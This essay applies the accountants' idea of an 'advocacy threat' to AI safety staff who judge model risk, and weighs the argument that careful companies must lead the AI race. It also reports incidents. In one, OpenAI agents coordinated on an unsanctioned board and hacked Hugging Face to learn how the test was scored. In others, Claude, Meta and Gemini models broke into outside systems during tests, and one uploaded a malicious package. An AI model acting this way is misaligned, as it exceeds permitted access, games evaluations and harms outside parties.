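# The "better us than them" belief and its influence on AI safety judgments

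## What is an advocacy threat, and how does it apply to AI safety staff?

Auditors use the term "advocacy threat" for the danger that commitment to one side poses to objective judgment. Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for severe dangers, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Employees run most of these tests and interpret the results, which inform decisions about which protections a model needs and whether the company can release it. At safety-focused companies, many employees also believe the world is better off if their own company leads the field, and that belief commits them to one side.

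Suppose a safety lead at such a company faces a release decision tomorrow. The lead's team has tested whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some scores fall below the level that would cause alarm, others fall above it, and the experts who read the transcripts disagree, so the evidence doesn't settle whether the model is too dangerous for its present safeguards. A rival that the lead considers reckless will release its own model next week. The company's release will go ahead unless the lead finds the model too dangerous, in which case the company loses a month or two.

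The scene is invented, but companies have reported doubts of this kind. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The dangers differ, so the cases are not strictly comparable, but only Anthropic reported a negative finding despite its doubt.

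The safety lead's worry about the rival rests on a wider belief, the mission rationale. According to this belief, someone will build very capable AI whether or not careful companies take part, so a careful company should stay at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time). Otherwise, less careful rivals would lead.

### How a company decides whether a model is too dangerous

A version of that belief appears in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), where Anthropic writes that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy is a safety framework, meaning a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for how it must respond to the results. Anthropic published the first such framework, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones,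 according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, or measures that lower the risk from it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic results. The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the defences, and security controls.

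The risk determination is the formal finding on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its remaining risk is acceptable. A test score rarely settles either point. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Someone has to judge whether to expect a doubling and whether automation could plausibly account for much of it. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026, it conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

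Anthropic publishes its determinations in a Risk Report every three to six months, and separately analyses any significantly more capable model it releases. The August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) as a chain of claims graded in words. It rates expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe misalignment that pervades a model and has escaped notice as "very unlikely". A supporting claim about the training process is rated only "somewhat unlikely". An expert could raise or lower one of these grades without misreporting any test results.

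Under the policy, Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive the draft and the feedback and make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are told afterwards. They have to approve the report only if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Anthropic commits to a full outside review when the Trust requests one, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

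OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a similar process, in which an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At both companies, the people who prepare the judgment and the people who approve it work for the company whose model is being judged.

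### The accountants' five threats

Accountants have detailed rules for this position, in which an interested party pays for a judgment that other people rely on. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains an international code of ethics. *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), part of the rulebook of the accountancy body ACCA, reprints the 2025 edition. The IESBA sorts threats to an accountant's objectivity and other duties into five categories. The right-hand column of the table below applies each category to the safety lead.

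| Threat | What might distort the judgment | Counterpart for the safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest | Shares, a bonus, hopes of promotion |
| Self-review | Reliance on one's own earlier work or a colleague's | Judging safeguards that the lead helped to design |
| Advocacy | Promoting the position of a client or employer | Commitment to keeping the company at the frontier |
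| Familiarity | Sympathy that grows from a long or close relationship | Years spent beside the team that trained the model |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure | Fear of dismissal over a costly delay |

The IESBA defines an advocacy threat as the threat that a professional accountant "will promote a client's or employing organization's position ...". Because the definition includes employees who promote their employer's position, the term fits in-house staff at AI companies as well as outside auditors and consultants.

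The concept fits AI safety staff less closely than its definition suggests, though. The IESBA allows in-house accountants to promote their employer's position in pursuit of its legitimate goals, as long as they state nothing false or misleading, and says that this usually creates no advocacy threat. The Code's only example of an in-house advocacy threat is an accountant who could manipulate information in a prospectus to get better financing. Both passages in ACCA's text concern what an accountant tells other people, whereas the safety lead's difficulty arises earlier, when the lead is reaching a conclusion.

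*Exploring the IESBA Code*, a training guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes a case much closer to the safety lead's. A director of accounting policy works for a manufacturer that has lost market share. The chief executive wants to enter a new market and has promised large bonuses, but some emails hint at bribery. To assess the advocacy threat, the director has to consider whether they might overstate the plan's legitimacy, despite the bribery concern, to promote the company's interests. The safety lead is in roughly the same position, with ambiguous test results instead of the emails and a rival's release instead of the lost market share.

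A safety lead may feel little loyalty to the company itself and care mainly about AI going well for the world, which sounds more like a cause than an employer's position. The mission rationale removes most of this distinction, because it treats the company's place at the frontier as the means of serving the cause. Someone who accepts it will usually see helping the company stay ahead as helping the world.

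### Independence and the informed outsider

Auditors must be independent, and the IESBA divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means being able to reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. An auditor who owned shares in a client but judged its accounts fairly would have independence of mind but not independence in appearance.

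Accountants check their conclusions by considering whether a reasonable and informed third party would probably reach the same ones after weighing all the facts that the accountants knew or should have known at the time. This imagined person need not be an accountant but has enough knowledge and experience to evaluate the conclusions impartially.

For the safety lead, the third party might be a biosecurity expert who has read every transcript and does not care which company is ahead. The test works well when the results are clear. If the expert would call the model dangerous and the lead has cleared it, something has gone wrong. The test is much less useful for a borderline risk determination, where the evidence supports either answer, because an impartial expert might also have reached either one. The lead could still use the test to ask whether the same results would have been enough to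 clear the rival's model.

### Would the pull remain without the money?

Self-interest and advocacy will often push the safety lead in the same direction, so an observer can't easily tell them apart. One way to separate them is to imagine that the lead has a private income, owns no shares and will retire next month whatever happens. If the pull towards a favourable finding disappears, it was a self-interest threat. But the lead may still feel that a delay would let a reckless company get ahead, and may interpret the ambiguous transcripts more favourably for that reason. In that case, at least part of the pull came from advocacy.

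The IESBA's self-interest category covers "a financial or other interest", and one could stretch "other" to include wanting the mission to succeed. This slightly blurs the line between self-interest and advocacy threats. The distinction is more useful if self-interest means money and career.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.001% stake in the company is worth $15 million.

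An employee who holds a stake of that size and also believes in the mission faces both threats, and the Code would require an accountant in that position to consider their combined effect. The belief also gives the employee a more respectable reason to reach the finding that benefits their shares. The employee may sincerely say that the mission is what matters, and have no way of checking, even in private, how much the shares influence their judgment. Selling the shares would address the self-interest threat but not the advocacy threat. Passing the decision to a colleague who owns no shares would also leave the advocacy threat in place if the colleague holds the same belief.

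The mission rationale and a financial stake can favour different decisions. If no rival is close, the mission rationale gives little reason to hurry, while a shareholder may still gain from an early release. The mission can also give a sincere believer reason to delay, because a catastrophe caused by a careful company's model would defeat the purpose of having a careful company at the frontier. The belief probably favours release most strongly when a rival is near and the danger is uncertain, as in the scene with the safety lead.

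Anthropic's conflict rules for outside reviewers deal mostly with money and personal ties. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who do the work may have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals may not have family, romantic or household ties with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. These rules address what accountants call self-interest and familiarity threats. None of them covers a reviewer who has no financial interest or personal ties but is convinced that Anthropic must stay ahead.

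### Where the analogy stops

The IESBA Code does not bind AI staff, and independence would be the wrong standard for them anyway. The IESBA requires independence only of accountants in public practice when they carry out audits, reviews and other assurance work. An in-house accountant has a responsibility to further the employer's legitimate objectives, and no employee is independent in the way an outside auditor is. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) acknowledges that even a separate audit team inside an AI company may raise greater concerns about independence than an outside firm would. The IESBA does require every accountant, in-house or not, to be objective, which means exercising judgment without letting bias, conflicts of interest or undue influence compromise it. That is a fair standard for a safety lead, but it is an open question whether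 someone can meet it while working for the company and believing that the company must lead.

An auditor's task also differs from the safety lead's. An auditor judges whether a company's accounts are sound, regardless of whether the world would benefit from a favourable opinion. In its Risk Reports, by contrast, Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and when it relies on a comparison with rivals, those benefits can include "considerations related to our mission". The mission rationale can therefore openly and legitimately inform the decision about whether a risk is acceptable, but it should not influence the assessment of what the model can do, because a rival's release date doesn't affect whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon. The advocacy threat is clearest when belief in that rationale changes the assessment of the model's capabilities.

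The IESBA uses "threat" to mean a circumstance that might compromise someone's judgment, not an accusation. The accountant evaluates whether the threat is at an acceptable level. If it isn't, the accountant removes its cause, applies safeguards or steps aside.

Nobody appears to have applied the term "advocacy threat" to AI companies in print. The nearest attempt to apply the auditors' rules to them is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes rigorous third-party checks of AI developers' safety claims and discusses familiarity and self-interest as dangers to independence. Other papers have described something like advocacy under different names. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, as an example of motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one already wants. *Lessons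 from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers, and says outside review should counter two separate problems, confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. Conflicted incentives correspond fairly well to self-interest, but confirmation bias is broader than advocacy because people can favour evidence for any belief they already hold, even on a question where they have taken no side.

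## Who believes that their company must lead, and why?

The mission rationale is older than Anthropic. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the most prominent AI laboratory, the year before. In June Altman sent Musk a plan for a new laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as a basic requirement. Musk agreed, and that December they launched OpenAI with several others. The emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

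OpenAI's founders worried more about concentrated power than about careless testing at Google. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk, a fellow co-founder, that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most work better than people.) They added that they had the same fear about Musk, who wanted control of OpenAI.

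OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, argued that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that a company hoping to influence how AGI affects society had to be at the cutting edge itself. But OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. As a typical trigger, it suggested a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Under this promise, OpenAI has a reason to race only while the leading company is careless. OpenAI did not name an outsider to judge whether a rival is careful.

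### The same argument at new companies

In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mention personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had itself been meant as the careful alternative to Google, and within six years some of its own people had decided that another company was needed to fill that role.

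Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It compared supervising very capable AI to chess, where a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It also argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study, and that takes a company able to train them. This is a more modest claim than Altman's in 2015, because researchers need access to a frontier model, but it doesn't have to be the best one or the first. Anthropic wrote that it had kept its first Claude model for research in 2022 and released it to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

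Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, made a similar argument when he launched xAI in July 2023. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if he could. Since a pause did not seem realistic to him, xAI would also build AI and try to do it in a good way. Earlier that year he had said he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI.

The belief therefore goes well beyond Anthropic, and its critics treat it as the industry's usual defence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) writes that leaders of AI companies acknowledge a sizable chance of disaster and excuse themselves by saying that they can't stop AI development but can "race more safely than the competition". So8res is Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants companies to stop building superintelligence. Although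 this is an opponent's wording, it fairly paraphrases what Musk said about xAI.

Anthropic has also written the belief into Claude's constitution, which explains to the model how to think and behave. In an early version, quoted by the commenter kouteiheika on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be building one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to go ahead "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". Any group of safety-focused companies would fit this wording, whether or not it included Anthropic. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so Claude learns this rationale for the company's mission too.

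### "You can't do safety from second place"

Someone at Anthropic apparently put the belief more bluntly in autumn 2026, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment came at some point after September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stressed to reporters that it was only "a start".

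It is unclear who made this remark or what question prompted it. It comes from a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which attributes the remark to the company without naming the speaker, who could have been Amodei, another executive or a spokesperson. Basu doesn't mention the remark.

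Amodei seems to accept that the comment came from Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's account, he agreed that three items on the list "could have been handled better" and took responsibility for them: the "second place" remark, a letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins to outside systems, and a leaked draft AI bill. But he can regret how the company handled the remark and still agree with it, and the rest of his reply suggests that he mostly does.

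Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Calvin complained on October 19 that Anthropic's response to criticism of the leaked bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei answered two days later by defending what he calls the race to the top, the claim that a careful company at the frontier pulls its rivals toward better safety practice. He wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. One was keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, which "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei evidently thinks a lead is worth having, but he doesn't claim that the company should protect it above all else.

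Constantin paraphrased Amodei as saying that the race to the top works only at the frontier, which is a stronger claim than Amodei made. A month later, Amodei (2026) rejected that reading in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

The essay also explains how a careful company is supposed to influence the others:

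- Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that it publishes.
- Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals copy the practices to compete for staff.
- Its published risk analyses help the public to oversee the whole industry.

Amodei gives an example from recruitment. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A leading company can exert more of this pressure, but it also speeds up the whole field, which Amodei calls "a real tension".

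Amodei and Altman give different reasons for leading. In his emails, Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first because so much might depend on who did. Amodei wants the lead mainly for the influence it brings, and he writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. A safety lead who is weighing a delay might not notice much difference, because either reason makes falling behind look harmful.

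### Present, leading, or ahead of China

People who say that a careful company "has to be at the frontier" may mean any of three things, and how bad a delay would be depends on which one they mean.

| Belief | What would satisfy it | What a month's delay would put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A careful company should be at the frontier | At least one careful company among the leaders | Little, unless the company drops out of the leading group |
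| A careful company should lead | A careful company ahead of everyone else | The lead itself, if a rival is close |
| Democracies should lead authoritarian states | Any company from a democracy in front | Little, unless the closest rival is in an authoritarian state |

Most of the formal documents support only the belief that a careful company should be in the race, not that it must lead. This is true of Anthropic's *Core Views*, the "calculated bet" passage and OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI promised to give up the race to a careful rival. The warning against pausing alone in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is most naturally read the same way, because a company can keep going without leading.

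The evidence that people believe their company must lead is more informal, consisting mainly of Altman's 2015 emails, the "second place" remark and Amodei's statement that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company". Amodei does not always distinguish leading from being present. In October he wrote about being "at the frontier", a position several companies can share, and in November about being the leader.

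Anthropic's public statements on AI policy are mostly about democracies leading in AI. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, a response to a White House strategy published in July 2025, called for strict export controls and transparency standards as next steps for "securing American AI leadership". That October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported President Trump's efforts to expand energy supply "in order to win the AI race". In his November 2026 essay, he argued against stopping or pausing AI development, partly on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

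None of these statements implies that Anthropic should be ahead of OpenAI or Google, since any American company's lead would satisfy them. They can still make a commercial contest feel like a matter of national security if people talk about "the race" without saying who is in it. In the scene with the safety lead, the belief about democracies is relevant only if the reckless rival is in China or another authoritarian state. The rival could be Chinese, since Constantin notes that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses.

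Anthropic may have shifted over time from wanting to be present to wanting to lead. In 2023 it described holding back a model until others had nearly caught up with or passed it, and by late 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was explaining the advantages of being in front. But the evidence for a shift is only a handful of statements, and Amodei says that the company's theory of how it does good "remains the same today". Anthropic's situation has also changed, and a company has little occasion to explain why it should be ahead while it is behind.

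### What employees say

Founders and chief executives have an interest in believing that their company should exist. The people who test models and interpret the results may have different views, and a few have publicly explained why they joined or left.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written long reports on AI systems that seek power or scheme against their developers, announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that he would help design Claude's character and constitution, and that he spoke only for himself. He was joining even though he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in the double digits and thought the company was vulnerable to the pressures of a race. A job like his can seem worth doing whether or not Anthropic is ahead, because Claude's character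 matters as long as many people use Claude. Working at a safety-focused company is therefore weak evidence that someone believes the company must lead.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives the most direct account of how safety staff think about rivals. Benton writes that many of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies want to do what is right for the world but feel that their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place", but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building, and his former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone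 above 10%.

These people sound more like reluctant participants than advocates. They might welcome an industry-wide slowdown and still feel that their own company can't slow down alone. When a risk determination is borderline, their fear of the technology could lead them to read ambiguous results cautiously, but they could also be unwilling to hold the model back because they fear less conscientious rivals.

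Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, not that his colleagues are wrong about the rivals. He thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks even holding progress at its present pace could be a win. But he doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, so he has gone to work on independent checks. His description of his colleagues is first-hand, but he is also arguing for outside oversight.

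Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, was harsher. According to Nolan, he warned that the company was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction. Amodei had suggested in a television interview that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, but Coxon disavowed this almost immediately, according to So8res. Benton says that Coxon's resignation prompted him to write, and he presents the two of them as agreeing that AI companies in general are about to impose "an unprecedented level of risk on society".

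We can't infer what thousands of employees think from three colleagues who chose to explain themselves in public. No published survey measures how many employees, at Anthropic or anywhere else, believe that their company must stay at the frontier. One critic's impression is that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making models more capable because they want the company at the frontier, and would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

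Pacing the Frontier, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures by July 28, 2026, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so roughly a tenth of them had signed. The signatures show that concern about the pace of AI is common at several companies. They are the closest thing to a headcount available, but they are weak evidence of how many employees accept the mission rationale, because someone can want every company to slow down together and still oppose slowing down alone. Amodei, for example, signed the statement and defends Anthropic's place at the frontier.

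Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who shares the final decision on each Risk Report, has argued in public that the company's strategy works best when the company is in the lead. A survey would help to show how many of the people who run tests and draft reports also hold this belief.

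## Does the argument for staying ahead hold up?

People who run AI companies have personal reasons to believe the mission rationale, but that doesn't make it false. Applied to a single company, it rests on four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever the company does.
2. The company is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.
3. Leading gives the company ways to lower the total risk, including the risk from its rivals.
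4. The company's racing adds less risk than its lead removes.

Even if the first two claims are true, racing could still do harm. If a careful company's lead makes every rival hurry, the world may end up worse off even with the safest company in front.

### Will someone build it anyway?

No company can end AI research by leaving it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement, now has 1,386 signatories, who describe each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

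In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless called in September for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on preventing misalignment could greatly reduce the risk.

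Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two depend on rivals and governments. In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He seems to think that powerful AI is inevitable but that its timing can change, and timing is what matters to a safety lead considering a month's delay.

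Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable. He also points out that Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. But he reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. This is weak evidence against the idea that rivals will keep racing whatever anyone else does, since a favourable response doesn't commit them to anything.

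The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei gives up on a pause too early. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei suggests milder measures, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. Lifland's median estimate is that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

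China is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the race could stop, but even there the leader's speed matters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is even half right, how fast the followers advance depends partly on how fast the leaders do, so the claim that "someone will build it anyway" doesn't show that they would build it as soon.

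Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Even if they are right, each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### What if one company stopped first?

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who has written about AI risk for years, set off an argument about this in the autumn. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that a careful company must stop even if it expects everyone else to race on. His own first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last decades. His fallback, Plan C, works like this:

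- The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
- Near the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause among themselves.
- They spend their lead on alignment research, using the very advanced models they now have.
- They release a system at the last moment before a careless rival catches up.

Alexander complains that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues. If the careful companies have already stopped, nobody is left to carry out Plan C.

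Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered three days later in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), where he defends a conditional pause. In his proposal, one company announces that it has stopped trying to build more capable models, defines the pause to suit its own teams, and invites others to join and improve the definition. Its researchers move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If nobody follows, the company starts training again.

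This weakens the main argument against going first, because a company whose attempt failed would probably lose part of its lead but stay at the frontier. It also lets a company test the claim that "someone will build it anyway." The result would be hard to interpret, though, because a rival that kept training for three months might be refusing to join or might be waiting to see whether the pause was real. Irving concedes that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about each other's strategy, which they rarely do.

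In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and much of the hope lies in doing the fallback well. But he expects that, on balance, reasonable calls for companies to stop would help even the fallback.

None of these writers has shown that rivals would follow a company that stopped, but they do show that a company has options besides racing and quitting. Delaying one release by a month is a much smaller step than any of the pauses they discuss. The claim that someone will eventually build powerful AI is a reason to avoid that delay only if the month changes who leads.

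### More careful than whom?

A company that argues for staying ahead should be compared with whoever would lead in its place, who may not be the most reckless developer in the field. If Anthropic is winning, as Karpf writes, and it fell back, OpenAI would probably take the lead. Anthropic's argument for staying ahead therefore depends heavily on how much more careful it is than OpenAI, and much less on how it compares with xAI or a Chinese laboratory.

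The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D-. Anthropic scored highest, but its lead over OpenAI was much smaller than the gap between the top three and the rest. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The grades depend partly on what companies choose to disclose, so they may overrate the more open companies. Taken at face value, they support the premise well if the alternative leader is xAI or Meta, but only slightly if it is OpenAI.

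The grades also predate the break-ins of summer 2026. In the Hugging Face case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

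Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

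Amodei describes the incidents outside OpenAI, including Anthropic's, as similar but less severe. That seems fair, since nothing reported elsewhere involved hundreds of agents acting together. But luck may explain some of the difference, as Joe Benton suspects in Anthropic's case. Counting incidents wouldn't settle how the companies compare either, because a company that runs more tests, reads its logs more closely and publishes what it finds will report more break-ins than one that doesn't look for them. Still, the company with the best grade made the same kind of mistake as OpenAI by trusting a test environment that was less closed than its staff believed, so its advantage looks like a matter of degree.

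The way people reach this premise is also unreliable. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each set out to be more careful than the companies already in the field. If every company believes that it is the most careful, at most one is right. Employees at any of these companies may feel sure that theirs is the exception, but people at the others feel equally sure, so the feeling is poor evidence. They need evidence that an outsider could check, such as the results of the same test at several companies.

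Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a moral version of this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Alexander's Plan C with an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur and finds the same argument in both, despite their different tones, that "we are the good guys" and so we should accelerate. He argues that in many conflicts each side has equally good grounds for thinking itself right, and that a rule of doing whatever it takes to win when you feel you are right leads to ruin if everyone follows it. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's answer that his first choice is a pause that includes everyone and his second is a pause among the safety-minded companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one. This answer shows that Alexander does not want a race,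 but it leaves open who decides which companies count as safety-minded.

An unsafe model can be released even when every company is careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome. Suppose five companies honestly estimate the danger of the same kind of model, and four hold back. The fifth, whose estimate happens to be the most optimistic, releases its model, so the other four companies' caution hasn't protected anyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It means that a company has a reason to doubt its own estimate if it is the only one that thinks a model is safe.

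### A race against a rival who was not close

A company can also be wrong about how close the dangerous rival is. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, was one of them. The idea of the bomb appalled him, but he hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

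Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. By 1942 its army had given up on having one in time for the war, and its scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave Los Alamos, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience.

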